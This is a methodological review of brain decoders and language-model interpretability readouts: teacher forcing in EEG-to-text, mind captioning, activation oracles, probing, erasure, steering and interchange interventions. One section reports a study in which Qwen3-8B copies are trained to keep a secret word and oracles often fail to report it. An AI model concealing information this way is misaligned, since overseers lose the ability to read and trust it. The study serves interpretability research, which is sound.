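Suppose the correct sentence is "She sat down at the piano" and the model's first guess is "He". With teacher forcing, the model still receives "She" before it guesses the second word, and "She sat" before the third. It never has to continue from its own mistake, and a language model can guess words like "down" and "the" from the preceding words without any brain data. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several well-known EEG-to-text systems depend on teacher forcing in their evaluations, including DeWave, which uses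 it explicitly to prevent errors from accumulating.

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested how much the EEG contributed. They used recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences, and kept the test sentences out of training. A small transformer converted the EEG for each word into a vector, and a pretrained language model wrote the sentence. The researchers trained and tested this system on every combination of real EEG and random numbers. The scores below are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of generated words that also occur in the correct sentence, for two language models, BART and T5:

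| Training input | Test input | BART | BART, teacher forcing | T5 | T5, teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 39.3 | 16.6 | 43.5 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 39.3 | 15.4 | 43.5 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 39.7 | 16.0 | 43.5 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 39.7 | 15.5 | 43.6 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the scores, but they were almost the same whether the input was EEG or noise. A third language model gave similar results. Without teacher forcing, the outputs often began with "He was", whatever the person had read. For a lukewarm film review, the EEG-trained BART wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." About two-thirds of the training examples came from Wikipedia, so a biography was a reasonable guess for a model that had learned nothing from the EEG.

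T5 without teacher forcing is a possible exception. It scored 1.1 points higher when trained and tested on real EEG than when trained and tested on noise, and 0.5 points higher on a second selection of reading tasks. Jo and colleagues report no uncertainty for these differences, which could easily come from variation between training runs.

The result is strong evidence against these systems, but not against decoding language from EEG in general. d'Ascoli and colleagues predicted words from EEG above chance, though less accurately than from MEG.

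Some newer systems try to decode less from the EEG. *Brain-CLIPLM* first predicts a few content-bearing words and then has a language model build a sentence from them. If the predicted words are "dog", "bit" and "man", they don't specify who bit whom, and the language model will usually write that the dog bit the man. The accuracy of the predicted words is therefore better evidence about the EEG than the quality of the finished sentence.

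### Mind captioning

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, used language models to describe videos that people had watched or recalled. Six people watched videos in an fMRI scanner. Linear decoders used their brain activity to predict the features that a language model computes from captions of those videos. To turn the predicted features into text, Horikawa started from an uninformative placeholder and repeatedly masked or inserted words. A second language model filled the gaps, and the search kept the texts whose features best matched the predicted ones, producing a description after 100 rounds.

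The descriptions identified the correct video among 100 candidates about half the time, against 1% by chance. For recalled videos, the most successful participants reached nearly 40%. A prior can't easily explain this, because even if it favours common scenes, it's the same for every recording and so can't match each one with its own video.

It is harder to tell where the sentence structure came from. Horikawa shuffled the words of each description, so that "a bird eats a snake" might become "a snake eats a bird". Shuffling made the descriptions significantly worse at identifying videos, even when only the nouns were shuffled. The original order also fitted the decoded features better than every version with all words shuffled and nearly every version with only the nouns shuffled. Horikawa concludes that the structure came mainly from the brain-decoded features.

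The second result is weaker than it looks because the search had already selected each description for its fit to the decoded features. The description would probably beat its own shuffled versions even if those features came from noise. The drop in identification doesn't have this problem, but it could come from word order that the language model supplied. If the activity contained only "dog", "ball" and "chase", a language model would still write that the dog chases the ball. That would usually be right, and shuffling the words would make it wrong.

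Horikawa also trained decoders on captions with shuffled words. The resulting descriptions contained relevant words in an incoherent order, so the second language model can't impose coherent structure on every set of features it is given. But the structure could still come from the training captions. The original captions were all well-formed sentences about typical scenes, and Shirakawa and colleagues showed that a ridge decoder's prediction is a weighted mixture of its training targets. The participants were native Japanese speakers and the descriptions were in English, so at least the English wording came from the captions and language models.

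Horikawa acknowledges that the method may depend on typical scenes and proposes testing it with controlled, unusual ones. A decoder that could distinguish a video of a dog chasing a man from one of a man chasing a dog would provide much better evidence that the brain activity contained information about who was chasing whom.

### Questions about a language model's activations

Researchers have built similar readouts for language models. They run a target model on a text, copy its activations and insert them into a second language model, the reader, along with a question such as "What is the currency of this country?" The reader answers in plain language. It never receives the original text, so a correct answer must come from the activations or a lucky guess. But the reader may only have recovered the text from the activations and answered the question from that.

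Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with two methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes inserts the activation vector from one token into an untrained reader. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the vectors from all tokens and trains the reader to answer questions about them. The benchmark asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a control, the researchers gave the reader's original model the text and the question, but no activations.

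With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and reader, average accuracy was 0.64 for LIT, 0.38 for Patchscopes and 0.64 for the text alone. With Ministral 8B, the corresponding scores were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. Patchscopes did worst even though it produced one answer for each layer of the reader and an item counted as correct if any of those answers was right.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations at one layer. Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text with an average accuracy of about 0.64, the same as LIT's. The readers could therefore have got their scores by reconstructing the input and answering from their own knowledge, which is the language-model equivalent of decoding from the retina.

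To separate what the decoder had learned in training from what the target had learned, the researchers made up people with a home country, favourite food and other attributes, and trained only the target on their biographies. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with each person's name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people before training the target, this fell to 3%. After the shuffle, the decoders gave the original, stereotypical attributes more often than the ones the target had learned. They seem to have extracted the names from the activations and inferred the other attributes from the names.

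With invented names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every question, but this test is less conclusive because the readers had to produce invented terms they had never been trained on. After the researchers trained the reader on similar biographies, LIT scored 0.15–0.33 on new people and a simple linear probe scored 0.18–0.38. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so neither result is far above guessing. In the reverse test, only the reader was trained on facts about the invented people, but it still gave some of the right answers when it received activations from a target that had not been trained on those facts.

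These results don't show that every reader works this way. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) describes work by Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced activation oracles in 2025. An activation oracle is a reader made from a copy of the target model, trained further to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could recover information that a target had learned in training but that was not in its input.

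### A concept the reader misses

A language-model reader can also fail to report information in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a word secret ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). Some copies gave clues without saying the word, while others mostly refused to help. The researchers then asked oracles to name the word from the copies' activations.

A clue about leaves can give the secret word away, so an oracle could succeed by using the text alone. To control for this, the researchers replaced every copy's reply in one condition with the same neutral sentences, such as "I understand." These replies contained no clue, but an oracle trained on the original Qwen model still often recovered the secret word from the copies that normally gave clues.

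One might expect an oracle to do even better after training on activations from a copy with the same secret word. It did much worse. For copies trained only on the clue-giving task, these were the average results across conditions:

| Oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
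| Copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The differences were smaller for copies that refused to help. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a copy with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. Both oracles read activations from the same copy, so the difference must have come from the oracles. Perhaps each had learned to treat a word that was present throughout its training as background.

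The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations inside the oracles. When the copies gave clues, the probes identified the secret word from a late layer about 93% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, even in oracles trained on a copy with the same word. The information had reached the late layers, but the oracle often didn't state it.

The probe results also have a weakness, because recordings from the same copies were in both the training and test sets. A probe could have learned to recognise each copy and memorised its word. Even when the copies answered unrelated questions, such as arithmetic problems, probes inside the oracles were right 60–70% of the time at that layer. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this problem for their probes of the copies themselves, and it applies equally to the probes inside the oracles. Testing the probes on copies excluded entirely from training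 would help to solve it.

Two other results support their conclusion. The oracle trained on the original model could read the same activations, and the probability of the secret word rose when the researchers removed the effect of oracle training from layers 18–23 of the failing oracles. The failure therefore probably arose while the oracle was forming its answer, rather than because the activations lacked the information.

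### Minimum controls

A text-generating readout needs at least four comparisons, all without teacher forcing.

In a noise-input control, the noise should have the same dimensions as the activity and the same number of vectors per sentence, so that both inputs reveal the sentence's length. A readout trained on real activity may do badly on noise simply because noise is unfamiliar, so researchers should train a separate readout on noise as well as testing the original one on it. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists further recommendations from a later paper by Jo and colleagues, including confidence intervals and effect sizes for the difference between results on real activity and on noise.

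Researchers can give the decoder activity recorded during a different sentence and score its output against the original sentence. This keeps the language model and the general properties of real activity, but the activity no longer corresponds to the sentence being scored. The two sentences should be similar in length and far apart in the recording, since neighbouring sentences often share a topic. If the decoder still scores well, it is relying on something the two trials have in common.

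A *text-alone* control for a reader of model activations gives the same language model the target's input and the same question, without the activations. For a brain decoder that continues a given text, the control runs the generator on that text without a recording. If text alone does as well as activations, the benchmark can't show that the target model added anything to its input. Questions that the target and the reader would answer differently are more informative, as with the shuffled biographies.

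Researchers should also train a simple readout, such as a linear probe or a word-level decoder, on the same activity, with the same split between training and test data. If the readout finds a property that the generated text doesn't mention, the omission is not evidence that the activity lacks that property. If only the text generator recovers the property, it may be decoding a more complex format or supplying the answer from what it learned in training. The other three controls can help distinguish these explanations.

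## Testing whether the system uses the decoded information

A readout can pass every control described so far and still recover information that the system does not use. In an early demonstration with neural networks, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander and colleagues, 2020) found that probes could predict linguistic properties that a network didn't need for the task it had learned. According to Ivanova and colleagues, one test used an artificial dataset in which the property occurred in a random half of the inputs, and probes could still decode it.

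Training penalises a network for wrong answers but usually not for carrying irrelevant information. Even random layers pass along much of their input, so a property can remain decodable simply because nothing removes it. To find out whether a system uses the property, researchers therefore have to look at its behaviour as well as its activity.

### Decoding on correct and incorrect trials

Neuroscientists can rarely edit activity in a human brain, so they often start by checking whether decoding varies with people's answers. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) did this in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, the study of shape judgements mentioned at the start. The pattern was stronger on correct trials in the lateral occipital complex but not in retinotopic cortex, the earlier visual areas laid out like a map of the visual field. They conclude that the brain reads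 out some of these patterns during the task but not others.

Higher decoding accuracy on correct trials than on incorrect ones is better evidence of use than decoding alone, but attention could produce the same difference in an area that plays no part in the judgement. Suppose a person is attentive on 80 of 100 trials and answers 90% of those correctly, but guesses on the other 20 and gets half of them right. Suppose lapses of attention also weaken activity in the unused area, lowering a decoder's accuracy there from 75% to 55%. The person was attentive on 72 of the 82 correct trials, but on only 8 of the 18 incorrect ones. The decoder therefore scores about 73% on correct trials and 64% on incorrect ones.

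*Neural Determinants of Task Performance during Feature-Based Attention in Human Cortex* found that fMRI patterns varied with performance in both occipital and frontoparietal areas. People attended to clockwise or anticlockwise motion, and the researchers measured how closely the patterns resembled baseline patterns for the same direction. All these areas may contribute to the judgement, but changes in attention could also affect them together. Attention could explain what Williams and colleagues found only if lapses affected the lateral occipital complex more than earlier visual areas.

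Once a person has decided that a shape belongs to a category, feedback from the decision may in turn strengthen the pattern for that category. fMRI is too slow to easily separate this feedback from the response that led to the decision.

The negative result for retinotopic cortex is even harder to interpret. The lateral occipital complex gets much of its visual input through these earlier areas, so the brain must use some of the information in them. If these areas encode the shape equally well on every trial and the errors arise later, decoding there won't differ between correct and incorrect trials. The decoder may also rely on a different signal from the one the brain uses, as Ritchie and colleagues warn about decoding orientation from V1.

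### Lesions and stimulation

Lesions can show that a task depends on a brain area. If damage to the lateral occipital complex impairs shape judgements but not, say, colour judgements, the area probably contributes something specific to shape. But a lesion removes everything the area does and may cut connections that pass through it, so it can't show that the brain used the particular pattern the decoder picked up.

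Stimulation can be more specific if neurons with the same preference lie close together. Suppose stimulating a cluster of neurons that prefer leftward motion makes an animal report leftward motion more often, whatever is on the screen. The activity then influences the judgement in the way its content predicts, which attention or general disruption wouldn't explain. Such targeted stimulation is much harder for face identity, where neurons with different preferences are mixed together, and probably for most differences between word meanings. Ivanova and colleagues note that interventions are typically less precise in brains than in artificial networks, where researchers can change any value and rerun the same input.

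### Erasing a property from a network

The simplest intervention erases the direction that a probe reads. Let h be the activity at one token and w the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The erased activity is

h′ = h − (wᵀh)w.

The product wᵀh is the amount of h that lies along w. Since wᵀw = 1, the new activity h′ satisfies wᵀh′ = wᵀh − wᵀh = 0 for every input. For example, if h = (5, 5) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then wᵀh = 7 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). A probe that uses w now gives the same output for every input, while the part of h at right angles to w is unchanged.

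Zero may be an unusual value for the network. If activity along w normally lies between 6 and 10, later layers never receive a zero there in ordinary use, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies a direction related to the language of a model's output, avoids this by subtracting only the deviation from the average activity μ:

h′ = h − (wᵀ(h − μ))w.

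Every input now has the average value along w. The direction still contains no information about the input, but its value is within the normal range.

Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property along another. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore train a linear probe, erase the directions it uses, and repeat on what remains until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measure how much worse the network does at the task it was trained to do.

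They applied this to BERT's last layer. BERT predicts words, and when the word itself was in the input, it got 94% right. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. All accuracies are percentages:

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
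| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing dependency information lowered BERT's accuracy by 87 percentage points, more than removing any other property tested, but the control of removing random directions lowered it by 82. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so erasing 738 of them destroys almost all the information they hold. When the researchers hid each word from BERT, as in its original training, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal. By Elazar and colleagues' own rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses dependency information when the word is hidden. The evidence that it uses part-of-speech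 information is much stronger.

By contrast, erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer slightly improved word prediction, even though probes predicted the boundaries well above the 59% or so that always choosing the more common label would achieve. The last layer therefore seems to contain this information without BERT needing it there. Earlier layers may still use it, because when words were hidden, erasing phrase boundaries hurt word prediction most in the middle layers, though the loss for phrase starts was small. A claim that a network doesn't use a property therefore has to specify the layer and the task.

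Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure. This result is weak evidence because it covers only six properties, and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738. The individual cases, especially phrase boundaries, are better evidence that probe accuracy doesn't show whether a model uses the information.

### Collateral damage and recovery

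A drop in accuracy could also come from other information lost along with the property. If the network's "instrument" direction also encodes word length, erasing that direction removes both. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT's output layer the correct labels again and retrained it. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so the erasure had removed something else there. Full recovery is a lenient test, because retraining with the extra labels improved even the undamaged network by 3–4 points.

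The words that BERT gets wrong are better evidence that the erasure has a specific effect. When BERT predicted hidden words, erasing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Random removal left accuracy on determiners at 84%. BERT also began to predict content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" for "and". For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards. A network that has lost information about parts of speech should make this kind of mistake.

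The random control matches the number of directions erased but not how much the activity varies along them. If activity varies more along the probe's directions than along the random ones, erasing the probe's directions changes the network's activity more, regardless of what they represent. A stricter control would also match the size of this change.

If erasing a property has no effect, the network may still get the same information from another source. Elazar and colleagues' method removes only what linear probes can detect, and later layers can rebuild the property from nonlinear traces or from other words. When they erased part-of-speech information at one of the first seven layers, with the words visible to the network, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6–13 percentage points.

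### Separating the probe's score from the output

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, intervened on what produces a probe's score instead of erasing the probe's direction. They replaced part of each layer with an approximation made of sparse features, each active on only a few texts. They then traced which features contributed only to a probe's score, which contributed only to the model's most probable next token, and which contributed to both.

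The table shows the effect of removing the first two groups from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, tested on 50 prompts per concept. "Changed" is the share of prompts for which the most probable next token changed.

| Model and concept | Original probe score | Score without probe-only features | Changed | Score without output-only features | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 | 0% | 101.82 | 100% |
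| Gemma, sentiment | 28.31 | −12.11 | 0% | 28.70 | 100% |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.44 | −16.39 | 0% | −20.91 | 92% |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 | 25% | 41.84 | 100% |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% | 0.43 | 100% |
| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 | 0% | −0.48 | 100% |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0% | 0.57 | 100% |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.09 | 100% |

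In most rows, removing probe-only features changed the probe's score but not the output, and removing output-only features changed the output but not the score. Truthfulness is an exception in both models. In Gemma, removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the outputs. In Llama, removing them had almost no effect on the score, but that probe was only 55.2% accurate and had about 11 features to remove, so there was little to test. Llama's sentiment score is also odd. Palit and colleagues say that it rose towards zero, as a negative score should when the features supporting it are removed, but it went past zero and ended about five times as far from zero as it started.

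Palit and colleagues conclude that a model's internal concepts and its outputs depend on separable mechanisms, but the shared features are evidence against a complete separation. Removing them changed 17–78% of outputs, and in most cases it also changed the probe's score considerably. For truthfulness in Gemma, the score fell from 41.87 to 2.93 and 67% of outputs changed. The probe-only features had a small effect partly because the researchers had excluded from that group any feature they traced to the output.

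The study didn't remove random sets of features, so it is unclear how often removing any set of the same size would change the output. This control is especially important because, as described above, partly random sparse autoencoders did well on several standard tests. Size alone can't explain the contrast, however, because for toxicity in Llama, the output-only group was smaller than the probe-only group, yet removing it changed every output. The study also looked only at the next token, while information about toxicity might affect what the model writes several words later.

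### Steering along a direction

Researchers can also add a direction to the activity,

h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the strength. If the model uses the property, a positive α should make it behave as if the property were present, and a negative α as if it were absent. Adding an "instrument" direction at the word "shovel", for example, should make continuations about playing it more likely.

Any sufficiently large change to a model's activations changes its output, so researchers compare steering along the decoded direction with equally large changes in other directions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did this for a direction related to whether a model's answers are correct. Results on 617 held-out questions shifted by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest negative and the strongest positive steering. Steering along random and orthogonal directions shifted them by less than one point,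 which was not significant.

Steering in other directions can have much larger effects. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes to steer models towards the opposite answer to yes-or-no questions. Steering in orthogonal directions also flipped answers, generally levelling off at about half, as would happen if the model were so disrupted that it answered at random. The probe's direction flipped more answers than the orthogonal ones in every combination of model and dataset, which disruption alone can't explain.

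Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to any particular direction that later layers respond to. Steering equally far along the direction of an unrelated property would be a harder test.

An intervention must also change the output in the way the probe predicts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of turning a probe for correctness into an intervention. The interventions worked mechanically and changed the outputs, but not as predicted. The evaluations were small, and a model may use a property even when interventions like these fail, because the best direction for reading the property can differ from the best direction for changing it.

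Probes, like brain decoders, can use one component of the activity to cancel noise in another. If one component contains the signal plus noise and a second contains only the same noise, the best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The property changes only the first component, so the average activity for the two classes differs along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights would also change the second component, which is unrelated to the property.

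Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activity for texts with and without the property, and Σ describes how activity varies within each class. The direction corrects for noise when λ is small, as the best probe does, and becomes the plain difference between the averages when λ is very large. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each push so that every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

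In tests of truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best direction for steering was usually closer to the difference between the class averages than the best direction for probing was. This was true for 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar gap between probing and steering when a model received conflicting instructions, such as to write in JSON and in plain text. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 for steering and caused refusals and repetition, while the average of four separate probes scored above 0.65 in six of eight cases.

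Successful steering shows that later layers can respond to a change in the activity, but it is limited evidence that they rely on the information when processing normal input. Near the end of a network, for example, adding the vector that raises the probability of "piano" will make the model write "piano", even if activity never varies along that vector in ordinary text. Erasure tests more directly whether later layers rely on the information.

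### Swapping activity between inputs

Researchers can keep interventions closer to normal activity by taking the new values from another input. To swap one direction w, they run the network on inputs A and B and replace A's value along w with B's:

h′ = h_A + (wᵀh_B − wᵀh_A)w.

The value along w is one that a real input produced, although its combination with the rest of A's activity may still be unusual.

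A good swapping experiment predicts a specific new output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". One hypothesis is that the model identifies whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. If researchers replace this information with that from a sentence where the first person is the giver, the model should output "Kristi", even if that name doesn't occur in the other sentence. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

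The information may not lie along a single direction, so researchers often train an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that rearranges the activity before the swap. They apply φ to the activity from both inputs, exchange some of the resulting components, and apply φ⁻¹ to recover ordinary activity. If the swaps have the predicted effects, researchers conclude that the network implements the hypothesised algorithm. This relation between network and algorithm is called causal abstraction.

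Sutter and colleagues prove that this conclusion is uninformative if φ can be any invertible function. They assume that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm, that different inputs produce different activity at every layer, and that for any answer, each layer has some activity that produces it. They also assume that the possible inputs are countable, as sentences are, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers. Under these conditions, some φ makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts.

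The reason resembles the problem with unlimited probes. Because each input has its own activity, the alignment map φ can in effect identify the input from its activity, calculate the algorithm's intermediate result and put it in the components to be swapped. After the swap, φ⁻¹ only has to return some activity that leads to the predicted answer. The swap can therefore produce that answer even if the network never calculated the intermediate result.

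The theorem doesn't establish whether researchers could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and tested them on new examples. On the name task, a nonlinear map scored almost perfectly on a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters at every stage of its training, even with random initial weights. The model itself began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Nonlinear maps also worked on versions with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

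A map's capacity can also change where a computation seems to take place. In a small network that compared two pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. For one algorithm, which copies the first input before calculating the answer, all the maps, including the nonlinear ones, scored about 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained, since the network's activity does seem to contain that input.

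Interventions therefore need the same capacity controls as probes. Researchers can test alignment maps of several capacities, score them on held-out inputs, and train the same maps on networks with random weights. On the name task, a linear map's success on the trained model is much better evidence than a nonlinear map's perfect score, because the nonlinear map also scored perfectly on the untrained model.

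## Which controls carry over from brains to transformers

Neuroscientists devised some of these controls for noisy recordings of a few hundred words, and machine-learning researchers devised others for networks they can record completely. A control is useful in the other field only if the problem it addresses exists there too.

### Five research goals

Ivanova and colleagues, who compared the two fields in 2021, match the readout to one of five research goals:

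| Goal | Direction | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability: can any readout predict the property? | Activity to property | No limit |
| Comparing feature sets: which set fits the activity better? | Property to activity | No limit in principle, but the sets must be comparable |
| Guiding interventions: which activity should researchers change? | Either | No limit in principle |
| Usability: could later stages extract the property? | Activity to property | Like that of the later stage |
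| Emergent structure: how does the activity arrange the property? | Either | Set by the hypothesis, and the simpler the better |

Decoders and probes need the fewest controls when the goal is only prediction. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of predicting from a brain scan whether mild cognitive impairment will become Alzheimer's disease within a year. Doctors need the prediction to be accurate for new patients, whatever the readout computes. A probe that warns when a language model is about to fail is a similar case.

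Comparisons of feature sets need a control for how rich each set is. A set that lists every letter of every word will almost certainly predict a network's activity better than a set of grammatical labels, but it explains little about how the network represents sentences. If one set determines the other, as a word's spelling determines its GloVe vector, an unlimited readout can't separate them. The 2022 paper therefore favours linear readouts for such comparisons, since a more powerful readout could turn the features of an early layer into those of a late one.

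When an intervention harms a network, the harm doesn't show where the network processes the removed information. For example, removing part-of-speech information from an early layer can harm a network that processes it only several layers later.

### Noise and sample size

Neuroscientists use linear readouts partly because fitting them takes little data. Brain recordings of the same word also differ from trial to trial, but most artificial networks have no internal noise, as Lindsay (2022) points out in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, so the same text always produces the same activity.

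d'Ascoli and colleagues raised their brain-decoding accuracy a lot by averaging predictions for eight occurrences of a word. Giving a transformer the same sentence eight times adds no information, because it produces the same vectors each time.

For networks, the noise ceiling also rises to 100%. An encoding model of brain activity may fall short because of noise, but when an encoding model of a network falls short, either the features are incomplete or the readout is unsuitable or poorly trained. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that encoding models are rare in research on networks, and suggest using them to measure how much of a layer's activity the known features leave unexplained.

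Recordings of a transformer's activity contain no noise, so the main uncertainty is about which texts researchers chose. Because texts are plentiful, even tiny effects can be statistically significant. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, trained ridge probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names, using either a language model's activity or static word vectors such as GloVe. Within countries, the GloVe predictions correlated with latitude at only 0.06. With 6,690 test places, this correlation would be highly significant if the places were independent, yet it explains less than half a percent of the variation. Places in the same country aren't independent, so Barenholtz calculated uncertainty by resampling whole countries. An effect size with this kind of interval is more informative than a permutation test that almost any probe would pass.

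Slow drift in the fMRI signal made neighbouring sentences look alike. Transformers have no equivalent drift if researchers run each text separately, but neighbouring tokens within a text still share most of their context. Researchers can control for this by holding out whole documents, just as they hold out whole passages in brain recordings.

### Voxels and units

An fMRI decoder can use signals that exist only in the measurement, such as some of the orientation biases of V1 voxels. Ivanova and colleagues (2022) cite these biases as information that neurons don't use. They also point out that many EEG and MEG decoders read signals from the whole brain, which no brain region could do.

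An ordinary probe of a transformer receives the same vector that the next layer receives, so researchers don't need to control for blood flow or for the mixing of neurons in a voxel. This advantage disappears if the probe combines vectors that no part of the network reads together, for example by concatenating the activity of several layers.

Selection is a bigger problem in transformers than in brains because researchers have complete access to the model and can search dozens of layers and many token positions for a good score. Barenholtz avoided this problem by choosing each model's layer with validation data taken from the training set.

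Lindsay proposes testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks. Researchers would apply a method to a network, derive a prediction from the result, and check that prediction by changing the network's activity. Several studies of networks have already found that one familiar measure, how selectively a single unit responds, is a poor guide to the unit's importance for the task.

### The word is already in the input

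A brain receives "piano" as a pattern of light or sound and has to identify the word. A transformer's residual stream starts with an embedding the model learned for that token. A probe that maps the stream onto GloVe vectors may therefore succeed before any layer has processed the word. Testing the probe on held-out words doesn't rule this out, because a good score may mean only that the model's token embeddings are related to GloVe's vectors.

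Barenholtz's results show how much a probe can get from the input alone. The figures are R² on held-out places and historical figures:

| What the probe receives | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-2.8B, input embeddings averaged over the name | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
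| Llama-2-7B, input embeddings averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

GloVe already scores 0.53 for latitude, and Llama's layers raise this to 0.88. Llama's larger number of dimensions explains little of the gain, since compressing its activity to 300 dimensions, as many as GloVe has, lowered the score only to 0.86.

The layers' contribution is harder to determine because differences between countries make up 96% of the variance in latitude. A probe that identified only the country would score 0.96 if it had learned each country's location from the labels. Within countries, Llama's predictions correlated with latitude at 0.35, and Barenholtz concludes that most of its advantage comes from placing names in the right country.

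That conclusion fits the scores, but the within-country correlation of 0.35 understates what the activity contains. The probe is trained to minimise total error, which depends mostly on getting the country right. When Barenholtz removed the part of the activity that a place's country predicts and retrained the probe on the rest, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55. That accounts for about 30% of the variation within countries but only about 1% of the total variance, so it barely changes R². A claim about differences within countries should therefore be measured against the variation within countries.

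Barenholtz also held out whole continents, which is stricter than holding out words. Every set of vectors then predicted the coordinates less accurately than simply guessing the average coordinates. This counts against the idea that a linear readout can recover one consistent world map from the activity. It doesn't show that the model has no map, since the probe had to extrapolate to a continent it had no examples from.

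The most informative targets for a transformer are properties that a token's own embedding can't supply, such as whether "record" is a verb in a given sentence. For other targets, researchers can use conditional probing with the input embeddings as the baseline.

### Learning from the same text

People learn what an accordion is partly by seeing and hearing one, while GloVe learns only from text. If researchers can map brain activity onto GloVe, they have related two systems that learned in very different ways. Language models also learn from text, often from the same sources as GloVe, such as Wikipedia, so mapping a language model onto GloVe may show only that both learned which words occur together.

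Choosing a target from outside text doesn't solve this, because text contains information about most things. Barenholtz found that the farther east a place is, the more similar its GloVe vector is to those of British spellings such as "organising", and the farther west it is, the more similar its vector is to those of the names of American universities. A probe can use such associations to estimate longitude.

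Static word vectors are a stricter baseline than keyword counts. Barenholtz reran a study by Tagliabue and colleagues, which found a direction in each of 25 language models that separates sentences about pain from similar sentences about fear, sadness and other things. On a score where chance is 0.5, keyword counts reached 0.73, averaged static vectors 0.85–0.88 and the language models 0.91–1.00. When the control sentences described intense positive experiences, static vectors fell to 0.66–0.71, while the language models reportedly still separated them from the pain sentences in every case. This difference is better evidence than the overall scores that the models capture more than static vectors do.

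In another of Barenholtz's tests, a language model wrote stories that each conveyed one of 12 emotions without naming it. Static vectors identified the emotion in 41–51% of new stories, compared with 8% by chance. A story that avoids the word "grief" can still contain the words that usually accompany it.

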